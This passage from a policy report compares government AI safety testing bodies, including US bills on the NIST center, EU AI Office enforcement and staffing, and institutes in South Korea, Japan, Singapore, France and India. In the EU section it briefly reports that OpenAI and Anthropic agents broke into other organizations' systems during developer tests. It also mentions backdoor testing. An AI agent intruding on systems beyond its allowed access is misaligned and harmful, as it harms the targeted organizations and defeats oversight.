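If Congress had passed the bill in its June wording at the end of 2025, the administration could not have abolished the center by order, because only Congress can repeal a law. The Secretary also could not have removed testing from the center's duties in a press statement, although the bill's catch-all clause would have let the director add to those duties.

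A statute naming the center would also have preserved its legal name through the autumn renaming, because Trump's order of September 29 did not apply to statutes. NIST might still have used the new term on its website.

The bill would have done little about the changes in leadership. It sets no term for the director and doesn't restrict removal, so the White House could still have pushed out Collin Burns after four days. The three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment after the bill becomes law. When Chris Fall resigned in July, the bill would not have required the Secretary to replace him by a given date or prevented the head of NIST from doing both jobs for months.

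The statute would not have prevented the halt to published evaluations either. A director who wanted to publish could have pointed out that the law leaves the decision to the center's director, not the National Cyber Director. But the Secretary appoints the center's director and can replace anyone who insists on publishing, so most directors would probably have complied. To prevent another halt, Congress would have to require publication by changing "may" to "must", with exceptions for details that help attackers. Two committees would at least have learned from the annual report which dangerous capabilities the center expected, though the report would not necessarily have been public.

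The effect on the June order is harder to judge. Under H.R. 9363, the director could have claimed a seat when the three lead agencies designed the new reviews, but only if their discussions counted as a process that the president's office had convened, which the agencies could have disputed. Even with a seat, the director would have had no vote on which models to review. The bill also wouldn't have blocked the reported plan to move senior officials into the White House, since it doesn't reserve any staff for the center.

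The center would have been authorized to receive $20 million, but would still have received $10 million unless appropriators acted. H.R. 9363 protects the center's existence and its list of duties. The center kept both in 2026 but lost leaders, the freedom to publish, and a role in the new review process.

### Private auditors and the June draft

Shortly before H.R. 9363, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a much more ambitious plan. Cybersecurity Dive described it as a 269-page draft that would regulate frontier models and address fraud and AI education. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the center license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that audit AI developers. Any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to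 hire one.

The center's director would decide what qualifies a group as an auditor and what counts as a conflict of interest. The center would receive the audit reports, publish summaries of the overall findings, refer possible violations to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke the licenses of auditors who did poor work. The director could also order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

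The draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029. It also let the center charge auditors and large developers fees, up to the cost of its work, and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. Fees would have protected the center from late appropriations or funding cuts better than any authorization, but they would also have made it partly dependent on money from the industry it oversaw.

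This version also had weaknesses. It did not require the center to be in NIST. It gave the director 27 duties, including combating fraud and identifying occupations that need AI training, so the staff could spend years on other work without testing a model. The section would have expired after three years, barely enough time to write the licensing rules and complete two or three rounds of audits.

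### The FRONTIER Act leaves the center out

On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), it grew out of the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the auditors, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them and receive their reports. The bill does not mention the center.

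The bill requires two kinds of audit. Every developer of a frontier model with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor annually to check whether it follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. That auditor needs no license. The very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the plan and the precautions are good enough. The licensed audits would work like this:

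1. An organization applies for a license. It submits a plan of the tests and methods it will use, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer hires a licensed organization and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the auditor sends the same report to the under secretary and the developer, listing any failures and recommended corrections.
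4. The developer has 14 days to explain its response, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary an account of the findings and publishes a redacted copy.

The licensed auditor must judge whether the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Judging this is much harder than testing whether a model can solve a set of hacking challenges, because the auditor must weigh likely everyday benefits against a disaster whose probability nobody knows how to measure well.

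An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use for up to 45 days. After a hearing, if the developer asks for one, the Secretary could extend the order for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The government could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. If the Commerce Department used those grounds for another order like the one against Anthropic in June, it would have to give written reasons, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

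The sums and duties in the three texts are easiest to compare side by side.

| | H.R. 9363 (June 22 text) | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | The center, in NIST | The center, no host specified | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Who licenses private auditors | Nobody | The center | The under secretary |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
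| Authorized funding | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | None |
| Fees | None | From auditors and large developers | From large developers, for the cost of registering them |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None |

In effect, Obernolte split the June draft into two bills, with the center in H.R. 9363 and the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. The center lost $80 million a year in authorized funding, its income from fees, and the only duty that others would have needed it to perform. That duty went to the new under secretary, with no funding authorized for it.

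### Why a duty may protect better than a charter

A charter is a law that establishes a body and lists its tasks. It stops an administration from closing the body but not from neglecting it, because few people outside it would lose a legal right if the work stopped. Under H.R. 9363, if an administration left the center without a director or testers, developers would lose a voluntary service, Congress would get a thin annual report, and a few members would write letters of protest.

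Under the June draft, every large developer would need a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment. If the center had nobody to issue licenses, those companies would have no way to comply, and both they and the would-be auditors would immediately complain to the White House. American courts can also order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. A judge could enforce a duty to issue licensing rules, but a duty to measure risks leaves an agency so much discretion that a lawsuit would probably fail.

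Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a licensed auditor would start a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on the work. If the under secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never start, so companies that dislike audits would have reason to be content with an unstaffed licensing office. Delaying the duty is fairer to developers, who can't hire auditors that don't exist, but it removes the pressure to keep the office staffed. By contrast, the bill's registration rule would take effect a year after enactment. A large developer could not then operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of a fee, so it would always need someone in the office to take both.

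However, a center that licenses auditors and refers companies for prosecution does more than measure. Companies let the center see unreleased models partly because NIST lacks regulatory power. To preserve that trust, the June draft barred governments from using developers' information to regulate them, but it also required the center to send audit findings to the Attorney General for enforcement. A company lending the center a model would have to trust that the testers and the licensing staff kept their work separate under the same director.

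A smaller problem that could do more harm in practice is that an understaffed center would do the work a court can enforce and postpone the rest. Its best testers might spend their time reading license applications. The duty would protect the office and its budget while the testing declined, so the center would look stronger on paper but be less durable in the sense used here.

Splitting the roles, as the July bill does, answers the objection about regulation but gives up the protection for the testers. It also creates a practical difficulty, because the under secretary must decide whether an applicant's testing methods are adequate, but the center employs the people in the Commerce Department who are best able to judge them. The under secretary could borrow those people, hire separate experts, or rely on the applicants' own claims.

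Congress could instead make other laws depend on the center's measurements without giving it power to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this in its rules on emergency orders. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant methods that the department has published and attach the resulting technical assessment. But if the department has published no methods, it doesn't have to prepare an assessment. If Congress required the assessment in every case and gave the center the job of writing the methods, the Secretary would need competent testers before restricting a model, and the developer would want them too, as a check on the Secretary.

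This seems the most promising of the designs, but emergency orders should be rare, and an administration could go for years without needing one. Requiring licensed auditors to use the center's tests would create steadier demand.

### The end of the 119th Congress

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, and the 29-0 committee vote will have no formal effect in the next Congress. The FRONTIER Act had made less progress. It was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action by either as of September 9.

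In the last weeks of a Congress, small bills mostly become law as parts of larger bills that have to pass. H.R. 9363 suits that route because it is short, cheap and uncontroversial. The law it would amend, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of an annual defense bill. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to add because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the act's targets. State governments that have just written such laws have strong reason to object.

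If the bills lapse, the members elected in November 2026 will have to start again. The majority party in each chamber picks the committee chairs and largely decides which bills get a vote, but H.R. 9363 depends less on which party has the majority than most bills do. Its sponsor is a Republican, and the science committee's leading Democrat wanted to give the center more money than the bill does. Reintroducing it would be easy, and the sponsors could also require publication, set a deadline for filling vacancies, and raise the funding to the higher sum.

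The elections matter more for the spending bills. Members can support the center in a committee vote without spending any money, but an extra $10 million or $90 million has to come out of an allocation that also funds the FBI, NASA and the weather service. The appropriators' decisions for fiscal 2027 and 2028 will determine how many testers the center can employ before most of a new statute could take effect.

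## The European Union and South Korea: bodies whose tasks are written into law

The European Union and South Korea each have a law that names the testing body and lists its tasks. Campaigners in London and Washington are still asking for such a law. In both the European Union and South Korea, the executive set up the body before the legislature passed the law. But the European law comes with the power to fine developers, while the South Korean one only allows a minister to run an institute.

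### An office inside a Commission department

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act but before the EU adopted it. The Commission acted then because it wanted preparations to start as soon as possible. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the office part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department.

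The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, gave the AI Office tasks but did not make it a separate body. Under Article 3, the office is a function of the European Commission, and references to the office mean the Commission. The office's staff therefore do the work, but the Commission holds the powers and decides on fines. In form the office is closer to the UK institute, which also sits inside a larger part of government, than to an independent regulator.

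The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. One unit works on AI safety and another on regulation and compliance. The other four cover robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society. Under the 2024 decision, the office must also speed up the use of trustworthy AI and make the EU more competitive. The AI Office handles both testing and this kind of promotion, which the British government separated in 2023.

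The AI Office can order a developer to fix a weakness, while an institute that only does testing can just report it and hope for a fix. The office also writes guidance, oversees codes of practice, coordinates national authorities and handles complaints. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's responsibilities at well over 100.

The safety unit is the part of the office most like a national institute, and it has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The office has also sought contractors, and the Commission says one part of a recent tender covers testing the safety and security of AI agents.

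### Two years to reach the promised staff

In early 2024 the Commission planned to transfer 20 people to the AI Office and recruit 80 from elsewhere. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how it would pay for them. The Commission replied that it would redeploy its own staff and use money from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for projects such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. It was not counting on additional money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027.

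In May 2024 the Commission raised the target, promising more than 140 staff for the office's first day, June 16, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported. An opinion article in the European Business Review, apparently from early 2025, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the act. A year after the launch, the office had more than 100 staff, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and Transformer found more than 125 in autumn 2025.

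The office passed 140 staff only around June 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave that figure when a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said that more than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower number for the unit that would use the new powers. People may have left, or Virkkunen and Stan may have counted differently.

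Senior posts took just as long to fill. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse was appointed (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, on July 30, 2026, three days before the office's enforcement powers began.

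Transformer's explanation is mainly about pay and hiring rules, and has little to do with the AI Act. Recent AI Office job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed but far below what leading developers pay, and rigid pay scales left little room to negotiate. Applications took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

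Transformer also reports a budget of €46.5 million ($55 million) for the AI Office, without stating what period it covers. That is less than half the £100 million the British body started with. It is several times the US center's annual $10 million, but it probably has to fund much more than testing.

### The powers since August 2026

The act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other companies' products, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although the act exempts some open-source models from some of these requirements. Developers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss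 of control.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents and other information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
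3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Before the second and third steps, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition law works in a similar way.

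Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the act also applies the 3 percent ceiling to companies that withhold information or refuse access, although Christoph gives their ceiling as 1 percent.

The AI Office does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for the office to test it. The office can insist on access to a model, but may first need to establish that the developer's documents aren't enough. The UK institute has no power to demand access, though it has often had it before a model's release.

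### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported them on August 26, so the earlier date must be closer.

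One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how they protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored what people did with a model after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports that the office titled its letters "Simple request for information". When the office supervises AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, a company may decline a "simple request" but must not give misleading answers. Requests about the underlying models, however, rest on Article 91, which does not separate optional requests from mandatory ones. Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding, and a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

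In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, and if it had lacked legal powers, it could only have asked again.

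Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, while the agents were running in the developers' own tests. If the companies successfully argue that such tests fall outside the act, the office will have little power over the stage of development where the summer's worst failures happened.

The published accounts of these requests mention no compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine. Demanding documents takes fewer technical staff than using the other powers, so an evaluation under Article 92 would be a much better test of whether the safety unit can do what the law allows.

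### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Act has already had one major amendment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the rules. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU published it on July 24, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

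The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for systems used in sensitive decisions about people were due to apply on August 2, 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect, and will now apply in December 2027. Those for systems used in products, such as safety components, were due to apply in August 2027 and will now apply in August 2028.

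The rules for general-purpose models remained in place, and the Commission's powers over them began on schedule. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect company premises and, when it finds that a company has broken the rules, reclaim the full cost of its supervision. Reclaiming costs could bring in some money, but only after the office has paid for the investigation.

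Legislators were aware of the staffing problem and added a paragraph to Article 64 under which the office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the act. This applies "Without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount is still set in the EU's normal budget negotiations. According to an introductory recital, which explains the law but creates no duty of its own, the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Anyone who thinks 40 safety staff are too few can now cite the law, though it would be hard to prove that a particular number breaks it.

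The AI Act protects testing and enforcement, because removing them would require the Commission to propose an amendment and the Parliament and member states to agree to it. The Omnibus took about eight months, even though most of those involved wanted it before August. In the US, by contrast, Howard Lutnick rewrote the center's mandate in a press statement in 2025. But the act doesn't protect any particular unit or job, because it assigns the work to the Commission, which can reorganize its departments as it likes.

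The act also does not guarantee that anyone will use the powers. Under it, the Commission "may" impose fines, and the office works under politicians who also have to deal with Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The August requests were a reasonably quick start, but a request carries much less political risk for the Commission than a fine would.

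### South Korea: an institute the government may run

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on November 27, 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. The government planned for a staff of about 30, somewhat fewer than the AI Office's safety unit has now. Like NIST, which houses the US center, the host laboratory does research and has no power to regulate companies.

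A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Under Article 12 of the act as passed, the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate an AI safety institute. The institute's tasks, listed in the article, include analyzing risks, developing evaluation methods, researching safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The government may contribute to its costs, but the article does not set a budget or staff size.

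Article 12 therefore permits the institute but does not require it. A minister could close it, or run it with five researchers, without breaking this article. The EU's wording is stronger on both points because the AI Act assigns responsibility for enforcement and, since July 2026, has required adequate resources for it.

Even a permissive article gives the minister a clear legal basis for spending money on the institute and makes it harder for critics to argue that the ministry has exceeded its role. The act also creates some demand for the institute's skills. Under Article 32, companies whose AI systems took more than a set amount of computation to train must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry. The institute's listed tasks include helping with this. If the institute disappeared, the ministry would need other people who could judge those reports.

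The institute has already outlasted the president under whom it opened. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the election in June. South Korea has remained in the international network, whose members Christoph lists. The statute does little to explain why the institute survived, because it was not yet in force when the government changed. As in Britain, the new government found no reason to close a small technical body that its predecessor had opened.

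### Do legal duties make a body last?

The European case supports the claim that writing a body's tasks into law helps its work continue. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the planned day, even though it was under pressure to simplify its digital rules and the American president was attacking them. The AI Office used those powers within a month. The US center had no such law, and that same summer an instruction that nobody had to announce took away its permission to publish its evaluations.

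The AI Office hired slowly mainly because of the Commission's pay scales, citizenship rule and procedures, which would also have applied to an office with no legal duties. Its legal duties made the shortage worse by adding work faster than the office added people. They also take up staff who might otherwise test models, since a regulator needs lawyers and case handlers. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, about four times the size of today's safety unit.

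Legal duties also help a body hire, though more slowly. Members of the European Parliament and think tanks complained for two years that the office was too small, and they could point to legal deadlines it had to be ready for. Without deadlines, a body can stay small and nobody can say what it has failed to do. The office grew from about 85 people to more than 140.

The second objection, that developers become guarded, is harder to judge. The office could not fine anyone until August, and Mätzler found its supervision very cooperative before then, so developers have had little time to become more guarded. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model may be an early sign. It let the UK institute test the model, but in the EU it offered access to the cybersecurity agency ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. Anthropic may have preferred to avoid its future regulator, or it may have thought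 that cybersecurity specialists were the right people to examine a model that finds security flaws.

The Commission has tried to keep some goodwill within the legal system. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice can expect more trust, while those that don't, such as Meta, can expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. This gives companies a reason to cooperate beyond what the act requires, but it doesn't replace the frank daily exchanges that British testers have had with developers.

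But a legal right to demand a model has the same geographical limit as voluntary access. No European law could have overridden the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. The AI Office can fine a company that sells a model in Europe and refuses to let the office examine it, but it has much less power over a company whose government won't let the model leave the country.

For a legislature writing such a law, the main lesson of the AI Office's first two years is that the host institution's staff rules can limit whom the office hires. The AI Act gave the office's work a firm legal basis, but the office still had to hire under the Commission's ordinary staff rules. The pending American bill, H.R. 9363, is weaker than the AI Act in almost every respect, but it would let the center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service rules. A similar clause for the AI Office, with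 an exception to the citizenship rule, might have helped its testing in 2024 more than another article on enforcement.

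## Japan, Singapore, Canada, India, France and Australia: small units inside existing organizations

Japan, Singapore, Canada, India, France and Australia all gave AI safety testing to existing organizations. This is quick and cheap, but the new institute inherits its host's pay rules, computers and other priorities, and the host rarely has a way to get unreleased models.

These institutes have different kinds of hosts. Japanese ministries share a secretariat. Singapore gave a university research center a government mandate. India and France linked existing laboratories without creating a new legal entity. Canada and Australia have offices in their industry ministries, although Canada's office does much of its work through outside researchers.

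| Country | Host | What created it | Money and people | Output and changes to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Secretariat in IPA, a government technology agency | Prime minister's instruction, December 2023 | ¥380 million, later ¥8.8 billion, from supplementary budgets; about 30 people in March 2026 | Guides for companies and open-source test software; expanding toward 60 people |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designation of an existing center, 2024 | S$50 million for the whole center | Reports on joint tests; same name and host |
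| Canada | Industry ministry, with research through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government announcement, November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research funding; partner in a British alignment fund since 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with universities and laboratories as partners | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | Mission funds and partners' researchers | Research projects on subjects such as deepfakes and bias |
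| France | Four public bodies, coordinated from the center of government | Government decision, January 2025 | Members' own staff and budgets | Work on the international network's joint tests |
| Australia | Industry ministry | National AI Plan, late 2025 | About A$30 million to start | New institute; an MP has asked for up to A$100 million a year |

The sums are hard to compare because Singapore's grant also pays for research on subjects such as digital identity, and part of Japan's larger sum goes to another institute for work on robots.

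### Japan: a secretariat shared by twelve ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for a Japanese institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. The institute (J-AISI) is a secretariat inside IPA, an agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five technical organizations as participants. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director handles projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

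This arrangement let Japan start without a new agency or a large staff, but J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the difficulties it creates in daily work. Participants in the "virtual organization" follow different rules for handling information and use different computer systems. Several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly, and limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit. The different information rules could be a particular problem for testing unreleased models, because a developer will want to know exactly who can see its model.

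IPA, which hosts J-AISI, has also become busier, so J-AISI is one of many demands on its managers. In the presentation *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, IPA executive 俣野 (2026) lists the jobs the agency has taken on since 2024, including financing for semiconductors and AI, and new work on cybersecurity. He warns that when an agency grows like this, its departments become isolated from each other unless it deliberately connects them.

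J-AISI has mostly published advice, including guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and incident response, and one for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released open-source software that companies can use to test their own AI systems. The guides and software are useful to a hospital or manufacturer adopting AI, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular new model can help someone attack a power grid.

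In April 2026, Cabinet Office (内閣府) officials wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute, that J-AISI, unlike the leading institutes, could not build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations. It had outsourced a test tool to NEC and other companies and released it under its own name. It had also given foreign governments a dataset made by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It did not check models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The officials blamed a shortage of people and money, and concluded that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

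That criticism seems a little harsh, since Japan chose this form to coordinate other people's expertise. But the Cabinet Office also found that J-AISI had not managed to direct the national laboratories and only used what they produced. An institute designed to coordinate needs some authority over its partners, or at least money to offer them.

### Japan's attempt to build a testing institute

On December 19, 2025, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed doubling J-AISI's staff to 60, with pay above civil service rates and secondees from every ministry. The committee also wanted developers around the world to ask J-AISI to test their models before release. On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, about the size of the UK institute. The Cabinet Office plans a smaller increase, to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

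The government set aside ¥8.8 billion in that year's supplementary budget, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous one. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, this is about $59 million, nearly six times the US center's annual budget. But a supplementary budget is a single allocation, so it is a weak basis for long-term hiring. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of the regular budget for fiscal 2026, lists only ¥1.1 billion for AI governance as a whole, out of about ¥503 billion for AI. It gives no separate figure for J-AISI, whose running costs may be part of IPA's general grant.

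Much of the new money is also meant to pass through the institute. 経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan from the economy ministry, shows the route for one program:

1. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the economy ministry.
2. The ministry pays it to IPA as part of the agency's operating grant.
3. IPA, acting for J-AISI, hires companies to do surveys and build tools and datasets.

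The program's targets are a guide, a risk-testing tool, three datasets, an evaluation program and a certification scheme. J-AISI could meet them all without testing any unreleased models. If contractors build the tools, J-AISI also has to make sure its own staff learn enough to use and modify them.

The planned secondments show a similar emphasis. J-AISI wanted 13 officials from the ministries, and the government planned to assign five of them to sector guidelines, data quality and certification, three to administration and three to security. Secondments help a small institute grow quickly, but these officials would stay for only one or two years, so it would soon have to replace them.

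J-AISI has one agreement with a leading developer, a memorandum it signed with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future technology. The main points in the Cabinet Office's summary don't include access to models before release, but the government hopes to test new products from companies that sign such memoranda. Under its plan, J-AISI would first build a test environment and then, by fiscal 2028, evaluate risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons.

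Anthropic's Mythos made the plan more urgent. A revised national AI strategy drafted in June 2026 gave J-AISI a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reported that the cabinet adopted the revision in July and called for a significantly stronger institute. J-AISI listed six teams in March, including one each for guides and standards, but its July organization chart shows three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

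Takaichi's party also wanted the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry to supervise J-AISI jointly and give it steady funding. Japan had opened the institute on a prime minister's instruction, but the Cabinet Office noted that joint supervision would require a change in the law.

### Singapore: a university center with a government mandate

Singapore's institute grew out of a center with a different purpose. In July 2021, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, both government bodies, promised S$50 million over five years for research on "digital trust", The Edge Singapore reported. In June 2022, IMDA chose Nanyang Technological University to run the Digital Trust Centre. The center was to study secure data sharing, digital identity and algorithms that assess whether a system can be trusted, according to an announcement carried by EDB, the country's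 economic development agency.

In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. According to the center, its new mandate covered testing, the design of safe models, ways to verify content, and governance. Because the center already existed, the institute started with researchers, offices and a grant.

The center works with IMDA, which promotes the technology industry and also helps regulate it. Singapore AISI gives the pair the broad job of developing policy, leading technical work, coordinating local researchers and dealing with foreign institutes. The university contributes researchers who are used to publishing. Officials can easily ignore university research, but IMDA solves this problem because it can take the findings into government.

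The division of labor is less helpful for independence. The government funds the center and wants it to support the digital economy. The center also has industry partners, including Mastercard, which runs a joint laboratory with the university. These ties don't mean that its findings are biased, but the center will probably find it easier to publish a better test method than a damaging report on a company that is about to invest in Singapore.

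The grant is another weakness. Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* dates it from October 1, 2022, so if it lasts five years, as announced, it will run out in autumn 2027. The university could keep the center open with other grants, but it would then have to follow the interests of the new funders.

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes early plans to work with the British and American institutes on joint research, good practice and training, but the plans did not mention sharing access to unreleased models. It is also difficult for a university to keep the classified knowledge that testers need for weapons research. Singapore has mostly concentrated on work that requires neither unreleased models nor classified knowledge, such as testing in several languages, and has become more influential in that area than its size would suggest.

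### India and France: existing laboratories under a shared name

France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, shortly before hosting the AI summit in Paris. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads it together with a directorate of the economy ministry. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a national measurement laboratory, and a government unit that studies digital platforms. India announced its institute the same month. The IndiaAI Mission, a program of the IT ministry, coordinates it, and universities and other research bodies do the work.

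A government can set up such a network without finding a building or hiring a large staff. Each member also brings skills that would take years to develop. France's measurement laboratory, for example, knows how to test products, and its cybersecurity agency knows how attackers work.

A network with no legal existence cannot employ testers, buy computers or sign a contract with a developer, so one of its members has to do so. If a company offers an unreleased model for two weeks of testing, the members must first agree which laboratory receives it, who pays for the secure computers, and who is responsible if it leaks. An institute with its own staff and standing agreements could begin testing sooner.

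Relying on existing laboratories could make an institute more or less independent. Laboratories with their own budgets and scientific reputations are harder to silence than a single office under a minister, and their experts would still be there if the government dropped the institute's name. But each laboratory also has its own director and duties, so it can easily postpone work for the institute.

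This loose structure is less of a problem for France than for India because France has the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models and fine developers. The Japanese Cabinet Office accordingly groups France with the EU, as a country that relies on law and market rules. India has no comparable regulator to support its institute.

### Canada and Australia: offices in the industry ministry

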